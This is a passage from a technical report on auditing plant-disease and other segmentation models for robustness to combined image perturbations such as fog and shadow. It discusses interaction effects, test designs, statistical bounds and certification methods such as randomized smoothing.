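The labels also changed for the crop and weed images, and robustness to fog or shadow would not help a disease model identify which healthy plants are weeds. The score is so low that there may be another problem. If the masks have three classes and soil covers 80% of the image, a model that marks everything as soil scores 0.8/3, or 0.27. The plant model scored less than half that, so it may have marked much of the soil as diseased, or the class numbers in the two datasets may not have matched.

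We cannot tell from either result whether retraining on perturbations helped, because Chaurakoti and Kar do not report how well the models transferred beforehand. The wheat score might, for example, have risen from 0.45 or fallen from 0.55. Running the earlier models on the same wheat photographs would show which happened, without any new labels or training. The crop and weed images could be used for this comparison only if the models first learned the new classes.

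An auditor could easily test how real shadow affects segmentation of plants. With the camera on a tripod, they would photograph a diseased leaf in sunlight, hold a board between the leaf and the sun, and photograph it again. If the leaf did not move, one ground-truth mask would fit both pictures. The auditor could then add a synthetic shadow to the sunlit picture in the same position and compare how much the real and synthetic shadows reduce segmentation accuracy.

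## Testing perturbations in combination

A camera in night mode on a misty morning produces grey, foggy images, and some of the leaves in them may also be in shade. The plant study's failure ranking does not cover such images because Chaurakoti and Kar applied each of their 18 perturbations separately. The drops they measured do not determine how far the score would fall under two perturbations at once.

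### Interaction between two perturbations

Let $\Delta_p$ and $\Delta_q$ be the drops under two perturbations applied separately, and $\Delta_{pq}$ the drop when the same image has both. The interaction is the joint drop minus the sum of the single drops:

$$\Gamma_{pq} = \Delta_{pq} - (\Delta_p + \Delta_q) = S_p + S_q - S_{\text{clean}} - S_{pq}.$$

If the interaction is zero, the joint drop is the sum of the separate drops. For fog and shadow in the plant study, that would be 0.0820 + 0.0326 = 0.1146, giving an mIoU of 0.592.

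The interaction is positive when the two perturbations remove cues that the model can use in place of each other. Suppose a model can recognise 80% of lesions by either colour or texture, 10% only by colour and 10% only by texture. It misses 10% of the lesions if the image loses its colour and 10% if blur removes the texture. If both happen, it misses all of them, so the interaction is 100 − (10 + 10) = 80 percentage points.

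Mütze and colleagues found that colour helps more once texture is gone, a positive interaction of 2.5 points of mIoU on Cityscapes and about five on CARLA. They retrained the model for each kind of image, so it could adapt. A model trained only on ordinary photographs might show a larger interaction.

Two perturbations that weaken the same feature can also have a positive interaction if the model's performance falls slowly at first and then steeply as the feature weakens. In the contrast tests by Lehman and colleagues, DeepLabV3+ lost about 6 points with 30% of the contrast left and about 35 with 10% left. Reducing the contrast to 30% twice leaves 9%, so the joint drop would be about 35 points, while the two single drops add up to about 12.

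A negative interaction occurs when one perturbation has already caused the damage that the other would cause. The leaf green and lesion brown used earlier differ by 90 steps in red, and fog with a transmission of 0.25 reduces that difference to about 22. If the model can no longer use colour in such fog, converting the image to grayscale does little further harm. With illustrative drops of 0.20 for fog, 0.25 for grayscale and 0.27 for both, the interaction is −0.18.

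The interaction can also be negative when the model fails completely. For grayscale and fog in the plant study, adding the two separate drops predicts an mIoU of 0.366. A model that finds no lesions could still score about 0.45, as in the earlier background example, which would make the interaction negative. The auditor should therefore report the joint score and the IoU of the disease class along with the interaction.

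Whether two perturbations together do more or less harm than predicted also depends on the rule for combining their separate drops. The plant model kept 63% of its clean score in grayscale and 88% in fog. Adding the two drops predicts a joint score of 0.366, while multiplying the two shares predicts 0.396. A measured score of 0.38 would be better than the first prediction but worse than the second.

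### Order of application

The order in which a program applies two perturbations can change the image considerably. Take a pixel with a value of 100, a shadow with factor 0.5, and fog with a transmission of 0.6 and a value of 255. The shadow alone gives 50 and the fog alone gives 162. Applying both gives

$$\text{shadow first: } 0.6 \times (0.5 \times 100) + 0.4 \times 255 = 132,$$
$$\text{fog first: } 0.5 \times (0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 255) = 81.$$

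Neither result equals 112, the value predicted by adding the two separate changes.

Applying the shadow before the fog matches the physics. An object blocks sunlight before it reaches the leaf, and the light that the leaf reflects then passes through fog on its way to the camera. The fog adds its own light, which the shadow on the leaf does not darken. Applying the fog first would be right for an underexposed photograph, because the camera then records less light from both the leaf and the fog.

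The wrong order, fog before shadow, would also make the test misleadingly hard. On an evenly coloured surface, the step at the shadow's edge is 162 − 132 = 30 with the shadow first and 162 − 81 = 81 with the fog first, which makes the false edge almost three times as strong.

In general, the program should apply perturbations in the order they would affect the light, from the surface through the air and the lens to the sensor, and compress the file last. *CoRE-UIR* (2026), a study of image restoration, follows this order for its aerial images by applying fog, rain or dust before motion blur or low light.

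The right place for coarse dropout depends on what the block represents. If a black block stands for a distant obstruction, dropout should come before the fog, which would lighten the block to 102 in the example above. If it stands for dirt on the lens, dropout should come after the fog so that the block stays black. Grayscale gives the same result, apart from rounding, whether it comes before or after neutral grey fog or a simple shadow. It has to come after a shadow that changes each colour channel differently, or the shadow would tint the grey image.

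Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, give a similar example with blur and distance. Shrinking an object and then blurring the image represents a distant object seen with poor eyesight. Blurring it and then shrinking it represents an object that is itself blurry, perhaps because its edges are damaged.

In *Beyond Additive Composition*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how far the combined effect of synthetic weather on real images departs from the sum of the separate effects. For one scene, they added the changes that haze and snow each made to an image encoder's features and compared the sum with the change from both together. The error was 33.0% of the size of the true change, and in another example, with haze and rain, it was 35.7%.

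They then darkened 200 scenes by a fixed amount while varying the snow, and fixed the snow while varying the darkness. More snow weakened the effect of darkening, but darkness strengthened the effect of snow. This makes sense if the program draws the snow over the darkened scene, because a white flake hides the darkening beneath it and stands out more against a dark background. These effects are changes in the images, and a segmentation model's errors may combine differently.

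### How many combinations exist

If order doesn't matter, 18 perturbations at one strength each form $18 \times 17 / 2 = 153$ pairs. Each perturbation can be present or absent, so there are $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ sets. Subtracting the empty set and the 18 single perturbations leaves 262,125 combinations of two or more. Some include incompatible perturbations, such as brightening and darkening, which partly cancel each other.

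Testing all of these combinations on the plant study's 1,247 validation images would require about 327 million predictions. If each perturbation could be absent, mild or strong, the number of combinations would rise to $3^{18}$, or about 387 million, each requiring a prediction on every image.

Applying all 153 pairs of perturbations at one strength produces 190,791 images, about a third of the number that Schiappa and colleagues tested with single perturbations. An auditor can therefore test every pair, but can test only a sample of the larger combinations.

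### Classifiers trained on single corruptions

Mason and colleagues tested whether models trained on corruptions one at a time can handle several at once. Their models were image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, so the results may not carry over to segmentation.

The researchers trained models on clean images and on images with one of six corruptions, each at a fixed strength: a change in contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation or a swirl. The test images had two to six corruptions, in 160 compositions. The researchers repeated the experiment with handwritten characters, small pictures of ten kinds of object, and the faces of 388 people.

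They compared three training approaches:

- Joint training minimises the usual classification loss over the clean images and all six corruptions.
- Contrastive training adds a second loss, which encourages the network to produce similar features for the same picture under different corruptions.
- The modular approach trains a network on clean images and freezes it. It then trains a separate module for each corruption, which turns the features of a corrupted image back into those of the clean one. For a test image with several corruptions, the network uses all the matching modules.

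If $z$ and $z'$ are the features of one picture under two corruptions, and $z_k$ are the features of other pictures in the same training batch, the contrastive loss is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z')/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z_k)/\tau)}.$$

The function $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.15. The loss falls as $z$ becomes more similar to $z'$ and less similar to the features of other pictures.

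Mason and colleagues show the accuracies as box plots, which the last column of this table describes in words. The ceiling is the accuracy of a model trained and tested on clean images.

| Corruptions per image | Possible orderings | Orderings tested | Accuracy, joint or contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | Near the ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | Far above chance |
| 3 | 120 | 40 | Fairly good |
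| 4 | 360 | 30 | Lower than with three |
| 5 | 720 | 30 | Rarely above chance |
| 6 | 720 | 30 | Rarely above chance |

Excellent results on single corruptions thus did not guarantee good results on combinations. Missing information cannot fully explain the losses, because neither joint nor contrastive training reached the ceiling on any pair, even though inverting the colours and rotating the picture destroy no information. With five or six corruptions, however, some images are very hard to recognise.

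Contrastive training was only slightly better than joint training. The modular approach had the highest average accuracy in almost every group, though contrastive training narrowly beat it on faces with two corruptions. But the modular approach requires knowing which corruptions each test image contains, and a camera in the field does not supply that information.

The modular results also varied widely between training runs. Mason and colleagues trained with three random seeds and based the main results on the one they considered most instructive. With another seed, the modular approach did much worse on faces. It is therefore safer to conclude that accuracy falls as corruptions accumulate than to rank the three approaches.

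They also tried undoing each corruption in the image itself, with a separate network for each one. This did fairly poorly on combinations of two or three corruptions, partly because the result depended on the order in which they applied the networks, but it often beat the other approaches on larger combinations.

### Combinations in segmentation research

Segmentation researchers still mostly test perturbations separately. Song and colleagues tested their six corruptions this way in November 2026. Cheng and Li also applied theirs separately, although their low-light test combines darkening and noise.

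The most extensive segmentation results on combined perturbations come from the 2024 preprint by Zheng and colleagues. They trained PSPNet with their sensitivity-guided method, which applies one perturbation at a time, and tested it on seven datasets. The combined perturbations came from an earlier benchmark by Shen and colleagues and changed only colour and light.

| Dataset | mIoU, clean | mIoU, single | mIoU, combined |
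|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 71.8 | 58.4 | 9.3 |
| A2I2Haze, ground robots | 70.5 | 62.0 | 17.1 |
| Synapse, CT scans | 70.4 | 34.5 | 15.9 |
| Potsdam, aerial | 67.0 | 60.1 | 19.7 |
| LoveDA, aerial | 46.5 | 38.8 | 11.3 |
| ADE20K | 33.9 | 27.3 | 8.1 |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 30.2 | 25.3 | 6.8 |

The combined perturbations reduced the score to less than a third of its clean value on every dataset. The interactions were not necessarily positive, because the combined test may have used stronger settings than the single-perturbation test. The single-perturbation test also included geometric changes.

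In the same experiment, better results on single perturbations did not always carry over to combinations. Zheng and colleagues compared their method with the best available training configuration for each dataset. On Cityscapes, their method raised the score by 6.4 points on single perturbations and 2.6 on combined ones. On Potsdam, it raised the score by 2.6 points on single perturbations but lowered it by 3.0 on combined ones.

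Other segmentation studies include combinations of perturbations but do not isolate their effect. *Towards Any-Quality Image Segmentation via Generative and Adaptive Latent Space Enhancement* (2026) creates low-quality images from random mixtures of blur, resizing, noise and JPEG compression. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) includes a test with noise on reduced-contrast images. Its summary score divides the average mIoU over all corruptions by the mIoU on clean images, so the average could hide a weakness to that pair.

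There is very little evidence on how perturbations combine in segmentation. To calculate the interaction between two perturbations, a researcher needs a model's scores on clean images, on the same images with each perturbation alone, and on those images with both together at the same severities. There seems to be no published set of such scores for fog, grayscale, dropout and shadow.

SCD-15, a dataset that Tang and colleagues built for image restoration, could help fill this gap. It contains all 15 combinations of low light, haze, rain and snow, including each condition alone, at three severities on 2,000 Cityscapes images. Researchers could run a segmentation model on these images and score it wherever Cityscapes provides masks.

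### A workable test design

The auditor should start with combinations that users are likely to encounter. For plant photographs, these might include shade with a leaf in front of the lesion, or mist in a colourless image from a night camera. A hard-edged shadow in dense fog is a poor choice because the fog scatters sunlight and softens shadows.

The severity of combined perturbations also has to be plausible. *SpaceDG* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, uses six mixtures modelled on real situations, such as hazy views over long distances. In each mixture, one main degradation keeps its usual strength and the others are milder, so that several strong effects don't make the image unrecognisable.

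For the four worst perturbations in the plant study, the auditor would first test all six pairs at the original severities. The auditor could then calculate each pair's interaction from these six runs and the existing clean and single-perturbation scores. If the 95% margin is about 0.008, the more cautious of the earlier estimates for the ranking, smaller interactions could easily be due to chance. If the auditor tested all 153 pairs, about eight would exceed their margins by chance even if no interactions existed.

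Testing several severities takes more runs. Four perturbations at three levels each (none, mild and strong) have $3^4 = 81$ possible settings. A pairwise design covers every pair of levels for every two perturbations in only nine runs:

| Run | Fog | Shadow | Dropout | Grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | None | None |
| 2 | None | Mild | Mild | Strong |
| 3 | None | Strong | Strong | Mild |
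| 4 | Mild | None | Mild | Mild |
| 5 | Mild | Mild | Strong | None |
| 6 | Mild | Strong | None | Strong |
| 7 | Strong | None | Strong | Strong |
| 8 | Strong | Mild | None | Mild |
| 9 | Strong | Strong | Mild | None |

For example, run 9 combines strong fog with strong shadow, and run 8 combines strong fog with mild shadow. Covering every pair of levels takes at least nine runs, because any two perturbations with three levels each have nine such pairs. Mild grayscale means removing half of the colour.

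The design is good for finding failures but not for explaining them. Every run except the first contains three perturbations, so a low score in run 9 could come from fog and shadow, from the added dropout, or from all three. The auditor would have to test fog and shadow without dropout to find out. A very strong perturbation can also hide the effect of the others. If strong grayscale alone makes the model fail, runs 2, 6 and 7 are of little use for testing the pairs they are meant to cover.

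Pairwise coverage can also miss failures that occur only when three or more perturbations are at specific levels. The nine runs contain only 36 of the 108 possible triples of levels. They never combine strong fog, strong shadow and strong dropout, or apply all four perturbations at once. The auditor can add such cases if they are plausible, but good scores on the tested settings don't prove that the model will do well on the others. With only four perturbations, running all 81 settings may be worth the computing time.

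The saving is greater with a longer list, but a standard pairwise design would put too many perturbations into one image. With 18 perturbations at three levels, an average run would contain about 12. Limiting each image to three is more realistic. Each run then covers three pairs, so covering all 153 pairs at one strength takes at least 51 runs.

### Keeping some combinations out of training

If the joint scores are poor, the auditor can add combinations of perturbations to the training images. The program should apply the perturbations in the same physical order as in the tests. Someone should also check that the lesions remain visible, because fog with a transmission of 0.6 and a shadow factor of 0.5 together leave only 30% of the original contrast, although each alone leaves at least half.

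No training set can include every combination, so the auditor also needs to test the model on new ones. If the model has trained on every combination in the test, a good score may only mean that it has learned those mixtures. Mintun and colleagues found that augmentation helps mainly with similar perturbations, so the auditor should also keep close variants of the test combinations out of training. For example, training on mild fog with mild shadow would expose the model to much of what makes strong fog with strong shadow difficult.

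Tang and colleagues used a stricter separation for image restoration. They trained on 11 of the 15 combinations in SCD-15 and held out all four that contain both rain and snow. The training images therefore included rain and snow, but never both in the same image.

Their method, PROBE, had the highest average peak signal-to-noise ratio on the held-out combinations, at 35.4 decibels (higher means better restoration), compared with 33.4 for MoCE-IR, another restoration method. PROBE's average over all 15 combinations was higher, at 37.3. Part of that difference may arise because three of the four held-out combinations contain at least three effects.

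To find out whether the combination of fog and shadow is hard for a model or only new to it, an auditor can train two models on the same amount of data for the same number of steps. Both training sets include fog and shadow separately and in other combinations, but only one includes images with both. If the two models do equally well on images with fog and shadow, training on that pair was unnecessary. If the model trained without the pair does much worse, it may also do poorly on other untested combinations.

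The retrained plant model would be a good candidate for a first test. It still scores 0.0012 lower with fog and 0.0069 lower with shadow than on clean images, so if the drops add up, its score with both should be only about 0.008 below its clean score. Chaurakoti and Kar do not say whether any of their training images contained several perturbations at once. One run on the existing validation images, with the shadow applied before the fog, would show whether the retraining also works for the two combined.

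## What a passed audit guarantees

The retrained plant model had an mIoU of 0.7153 on foggy test images. This measured average describes only the photographs and fog that Chaurakoti and Kar used. With more work, an auditor can make stronger claims. A statistical bound extends the result to new images if they come from the same source and undergo the same perturbations. A proof covers every setting in a defined range, such as every fog density up to 0.02 per metre, though usually for only one image at a time.

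### Bounds for new images

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that requires few assumptions. The auditor scores each image separately on a scale from 0 to 1 and treats the $n$ images as independent draws from one source. With confidence $1-\alpha$, the average over the test images then lies within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

of the true average for that source. With 1,247 images and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.038, so a measured average of 0.70 implies a true average between 0.662 and 0.738. The margin is wider than the 0.0326 by which shadow lowered the original plant model's mIoU. If the margins for all 18 perturbations have to hold at the same time, the auditor must divide $\alpha$ by 18, which widens each one to 0.051.

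The margin is this wide because the inequality allows for an extreme case in which half of the images score 0 and the other half score 1. Real scores vary less, and a paired comparison takes advantage of that. With a standard deviation of 0.10 for the difference between an image's two scores, the earlier calculation for the ranking gave a 95% margin of only 0.0056. It assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, which a few extreme images can upset. An empirical Bernstein bound avoids the assumption. For differences between −1 and 1 with a measured standard deviation $s$, its margin is

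$$s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{14\ln(4/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}.$$

With the same standard deviation, that comes to 0.025, which is narrow enough to confirm a drop as large as the one from shadow. Bootstrap intervals can be even narrower, but their confidence level is approximate because resampling cannot produce kinds of image missing from the test set.

The Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds apply to an average of per-image scores. They don't apply to mIoU over a whole dataset, which pools the pixels of all images before dividing. Suppose one photograph has a large lesion with an IoU of 9,000/10,000 and another has a small lesion with an IoU of 10/100. The average of the two scores is 0.50, but the pooled IoU is 9,010/10,100, or 0.89. The auditor can use the bootstrap for the pooled score, though it works poorly for a class that appears in only a few images.

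It is also easy to overestimate how independent the images are. If the 1,247 photographs showed only 200 plants, the safe choice would be to average the scores for each plant and set $n = 200$, which gives a margin of 0.096. A formal bound also requires images that were not used in any way to build the model, so the retrained plant model would probably need a fresh set.

Some users care less about the average than about how often the model fails badly, for example by scoring below 0.3 on an image. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 with $n = 1{,}247$ gives $q = 0.0024$. An auditor who sees no failures can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.24%. A service that processes 10,000 photographs a day could still fail badly on about 24 of them. To lower the limit to one in 100,000,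 the auditor would need about 300,000 images without a failure.

All of these bounds leave out conditions that were not in the audit. Suppose the audited average is 0.70, but 10% of the images in use contain untested combinations of perturbations. The model could score zero on every one of them, so the guaranteed overall average is only

$$0.9 \times 0.70 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.63.$$

Replacing 0.70 with its lower Hoeffding limit of 0.662 reduces this to 0.60. The real average is probably higher, but the audit contains no evidence of how much.

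### Proving every level of haze

Testing at several severities can miss a failure between them. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from its study of small image classifiers. Its haze is fog without depth, with a single solid colour and a transmission of $1-\epsilon$. In ordinary tests, a classifier seemed to label one picture of a truck correctly up to $\epsilon = 0.365$. Marabou, a program for proving properties of neural networks, found an error at 0.072. The classifier labelled the truck as a car from there to at least 0.15, and was right again at 0.18. The tests had used a binary search, which starts at 0.5 and moves down to 0.25 after a failure. The classifier was presumably right at 0.25, so the search never checked anything lower.

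Marabou searches for any $\epsilon$ between 0 and a chosen limit at which another class scores at least as high as the correct one. If it proves that none exists, the classification stays correct at every level up to the limit. This proof is possible because many networks consist only of linear steps and a rule that sets negative values to zero. As $\epsilon$ rises, each class score changes linearly, bending only where an internal value crosses zero. Between neighboring bends, the correct class's lead is smallest at one end. For a single haze setting, checking the bends and the ends of the range therefore covers every value in between.

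This is hard for large networks because they have so many bends. Paterson and colleagues ran the proofs on their simplest networks, using 30 images at a time, each 32 pixels square. The network that mislabelled the truck classified only about 49% of unaltered pictures correctly. They studied contrast and blur only with ordinary tests, not proofs.

Proofs about how a network handles changes in appearance are quick when the network has few outputs. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2025 paper, reports checks on driving controllers at 80% to 120% of the original brightness that took less than a second. A segmentation model must assign a class to each pixel, and there can be millions. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe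 neural network verification as an open problem. The designers of one benchmark in the contest limited vision transformers to at most 76,000 weights because such models are hard to verify. The small SegFormer in the earlier grayscale experiment has 13.7 million. The contest also includes much larger networks, such as image generators with up to 68 million weights, but only five input numbers vary in that benchmark. The contest's overview labels none of the benchmarks as segmentation, though it leaves the application blank for a few.

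### Randomized smoothing

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing the inside of the network. They replaced its prediction with a vote over noisy copies of the image:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of ten copies, run the model on them, and note the most common class at each pixel.
2. Run the model on 100 new noisy copies and count how often each pixel gets that class.
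3. Test whether the true probability of the class is above a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.75.
4. Keep the label where the test succeeds, and abstain everywhere else.

The guarantee follows from how little a small alteration can change the vote. If an alteration moves the image by a distance $r$, the probability of the winning class can fall from $\tau$ to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) - r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than

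$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius $R$ is 0.17. Fischer and colleagues set the confidence to 99.9% for all the labels in an image together, which makes the test in step 3 strict. For a single pixel, 90 votes out of 100 would be strong evidence that the true probability is above 0.75. But a Cityscapes image has about two million pixels, and with the simplest correction for that many tests, each pixel needs at least 98 votes. Fischer and colleagues used a slightly more lenient correction.

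On full-size Cityscapes images, an ordinary HRNet had an mIoU of 0.81. A version trained on noisy images had 0.57, and its certified vote had 0.59 while abstaining on 11% of pixels. The vote scored slightly higher because the model mostly abstained where it would have been wrong. An auditor should therefore report the abstention rate next to a certified score. Doubling the noise to get a certified radius of 0.34 lowered mIoU to 0.06 and raised abstentions to 40%.

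A certified label can also be wrong, since the guarantee is only that the label will not change. The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies, so it does not hold if a developer deploys the original network without them.

The certified alterations are tiny. The distance $r$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values. If those values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.17 allows one value to change by 43 steps out of 255, or all six million values to change by about 0.02 steps each. Even a thin fog that removes 5% of the contrast can raise a dark pixel from 40 to 48.

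### Certificates for named changes

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, applied the randomness to the setting of a named change instead of to the pixels. For brightness, the classifier votes over copies that are randomly lighter or darker. This works because two brightness changes in a row equal one larger change. If $\phi(x,\alpha)$ is image $x$ with the change applied at strength $\alpha$, the condition is

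$$\phi(\phi(x,\alpha),\beta) = \phi(x,\alpha+\beta).$$

Brightening the picture then only moves the centre of the random shifts used in the vote, and the same calculation gives a radius in units of brightness. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the winning class has a probability of at least 0.9, the classification is safe for any uniform shift up to $0.2 \times 1.28 = 0.256$, or 65 steps. On a Cityscapes image, the distance between the original and a version brightened by that much would be almost 4,000 times the radius of 0.17 in the previous example.

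Li and colleagues also certified blur, contrast and translation, as well as all four changes together, because the combination follows a more general version of the rule. Rotation doesn't follow it, since rotating an image requires estimating new pixel values. They handled rotation by sampling many angles and bounding the possible error between them. On ImageNet, they could guarantee correct classification for 30.4% of test images under any rotation up to 30 degrees.

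The fog formula also satisfies the rule if the fog colour and the depth map stay fixed. Adding fog with a density of 0.01 and then 0.02 produces the same image as adding fog with a density of 0.03, apart from rounding. Fischer and colleagues point out that their pixel-by-pixel vote can use other kinds of randomness, so the two methods together could probably certify a segmentation model over a range of fog densities, though neither group did this.

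Testing a single photograph under complete grayscale doesn't require such a method. Complete grayscale has only one setting, so running the model once on the converted photograph shows how the model segments it.

Fog and a partial shadow are harder to certify together. If a program applies a shadow and then fog, then repeats both steps, the second shadow darkens the light that the first fog added, but only inside the shaded region. No single shadow followed by a single fog produces that image, so a certificate for the combination would need its own proof.

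### What segmentation certificates cover now

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for noisy copies. It introduced a version of DeepLabV3 whose outputs can change by at most $L$ times the change in the image. If a pixel's top class leads the runner-up by $M$, changing its label takes an alteration of size at least $M/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$. To change several labels, the squared size of the alteration must be at least the sum of the squares of these minimum sizes, which limits how many labels one alteration can change. If the three least secure pixels require at least 0.03, 0.04 and 0.12, an alteration of size 0.1 can change at most two labels, because $0.03^2 + 0.04^2$ is below $0.1^2$ but adding $0.12^2$ brings the sum above it.

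At a radius of 0.17 on Cityscapes, their network guaranteed 77.3% pixel accuracy, compared with 84.8% for smoothing with 120 model runs. The guarantee was much weaker for polyps in endoscopy images, where an alteration of size 0.1 could make the network miss up to 61% of polyp pixels. The method also requires a specially trained network without standard self-attention, so it cannot certify SegFormer or the existing plant model.

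In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) ran segmentation models on 8,000 versions of an image, each with randomly selected bright pixels darkened. They then calculated ranges for the output scores that held for all but one version. A pixel counts as robust if the lowest score in its class's range is above the highest score in any other class's range. If the ranges failed for more than 0.1% of darkenings, there should be more than eight failures on average among 8,000, and the chance of seeing at most one would be about 0.3%. This gives 99.7% confidence that the ranges hold for at least 99.9% of darkenings drawn in the same way. A rare darkening could still change many labels, and scattered dark pixels don't look much like a continuous shadow.

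The newest certificate covers the ways similar images differ from one another. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) find the 500 images closest to the test image and add noise only along the directions in which those images vary. For photographs of faces, these include the shape of the mouth and skin tone. At a noise setting of 0.5, certified mIoU was 57.4%, compared with 5.4% for ordinary smoothing, although the same setting does not mean equally strong noise in the two methods. They tested segmentation only on faces and expect ordinary scenes, where objects appear in different places, to be harder. If none of the 500 similar images is foggy, the certified region is unlikely to include fog.

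| Method | Changes covered | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | Any small change in pixel values | 99.9% confidence for each image | 93 seconds per image |
| Massena and colleagues | Any small change in pixel values | Certain | 0.1 seconds per image |
| Hashemi and colleagues | Random darkening of bright pixels | 99.9% of darkenings, with 99.7% confidence | 5.6 to 18.3 minutes per run |
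| Niazi and colleagues | Variation among similar images | 99.9% confidence | 130 model runs, plus a search for similar images |

The times come from different hardware and image sizes. Smoothing can take much longer to prove a large radius. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) put the usual requirement at tens of thousands of model runs per input. Their version reduces the computation almost tenfold, but they developed it for classifiers.

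None of these four methods certifies a segmentation model over a range of fog, partial shadow or dropout, so auditors currently have to rely on tests and statistical bounds for those perturbations.

### Combinations and a limited operating range

Every certificate begins by defining a set of allowed changes, as *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) states explicitly. The proof uses only the properties of that set. Suppose that, for the same clear photograph, one certificate covers every fog density up to 0.02 and another covers every shadow factor down to 0.5. A version with both fog and shadow belongs to neither set. Because perturbations can interact, a model can keep its labels under every allowed fog and every allowed shadow and still fail when both are present.

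A defender of audits can fairly reply that no machine works in all conditions, and that a model only needs to be reliable where people use it. The operator can limit its use to the audited range, monitor conditions, and send everything else to a person. Paterson and colleagues suggest using a sensor to measure the haze and switching to whichever model handles that level best. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, a 2026 paper about communications systems, recommends attaching certificates to outputs while a system is running and tying those certificates to the system's operating range.

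Monitoring can restore most of the guaranteed performance lost to untested combinations. In the earlier example, 10% of images contained untested combinations and the guaranteed average was 0.63. Suppose a monitor catches nine tenths of those images and raises no false alarms. The model then handles 91% of all images, including the 90% within the audited range, so the guaranteed average for the images it handles is $0.70 \times 90/91 = 0.69$, but people have to label the other 9%.

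This is a good argument for using an audited model, but it means the monitor needs auditing too. The nine-tenths figure has to come from tests on images outside the range, and those tests can include only the combinations someone thought of. A fog sensor would also miss a leaf covering a lesion. The argument is strongest for a fixed camera in a greenhouse, where the operator controls the light and can list most of what might go wrong, and weaker for photographs that growers send in from anywhere.

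### An audit statement

An audit statement should let a reader check whether a planned use falls within the tested conditions. It should also identify the exact model, because Chaurakoti and Kar retrained three, with clean mIoU scores of 0.7165, 0.7122 and 0.7111. The statement below covers the first model, the only one with published scores under perturbation. The last column lists what an auditor would have to add.

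| Item | Published result | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | DeepLabV3+ with a diffusion refiner, after targeted augmentation, July 2026 | Identifier of the weights file, software versions, input size |
| Perturbations | 16 of the original 18 (all except the two flips), applied one at a time | Code or formula for each, and the order for any combination |
| Severities | One fixed setting each, with no values given | Fog density, shadow factor, size and number of dropout blocks |
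| Data | 1,247 validation photographs from PlantSegV3 | Fresh test photographs, with the number of separate plants |
| mIoU | Clean 0.7165, fog 0.7153, shadow 0.7096, dropout 0.6832, grayscale 0.6375 | IoU for diseased tissue alone, and the scoring rule for hidden pixels |
| Uncertainty | None given | A 95% interval for each score and drop, and the method behind it |
| Untested combinations | All | Results for likely pairs, and the expected share of use outside the tested conditions |
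| Certificate | None | The exact set of changes, the confidence and the share of abstentions, if the auditor claims one |
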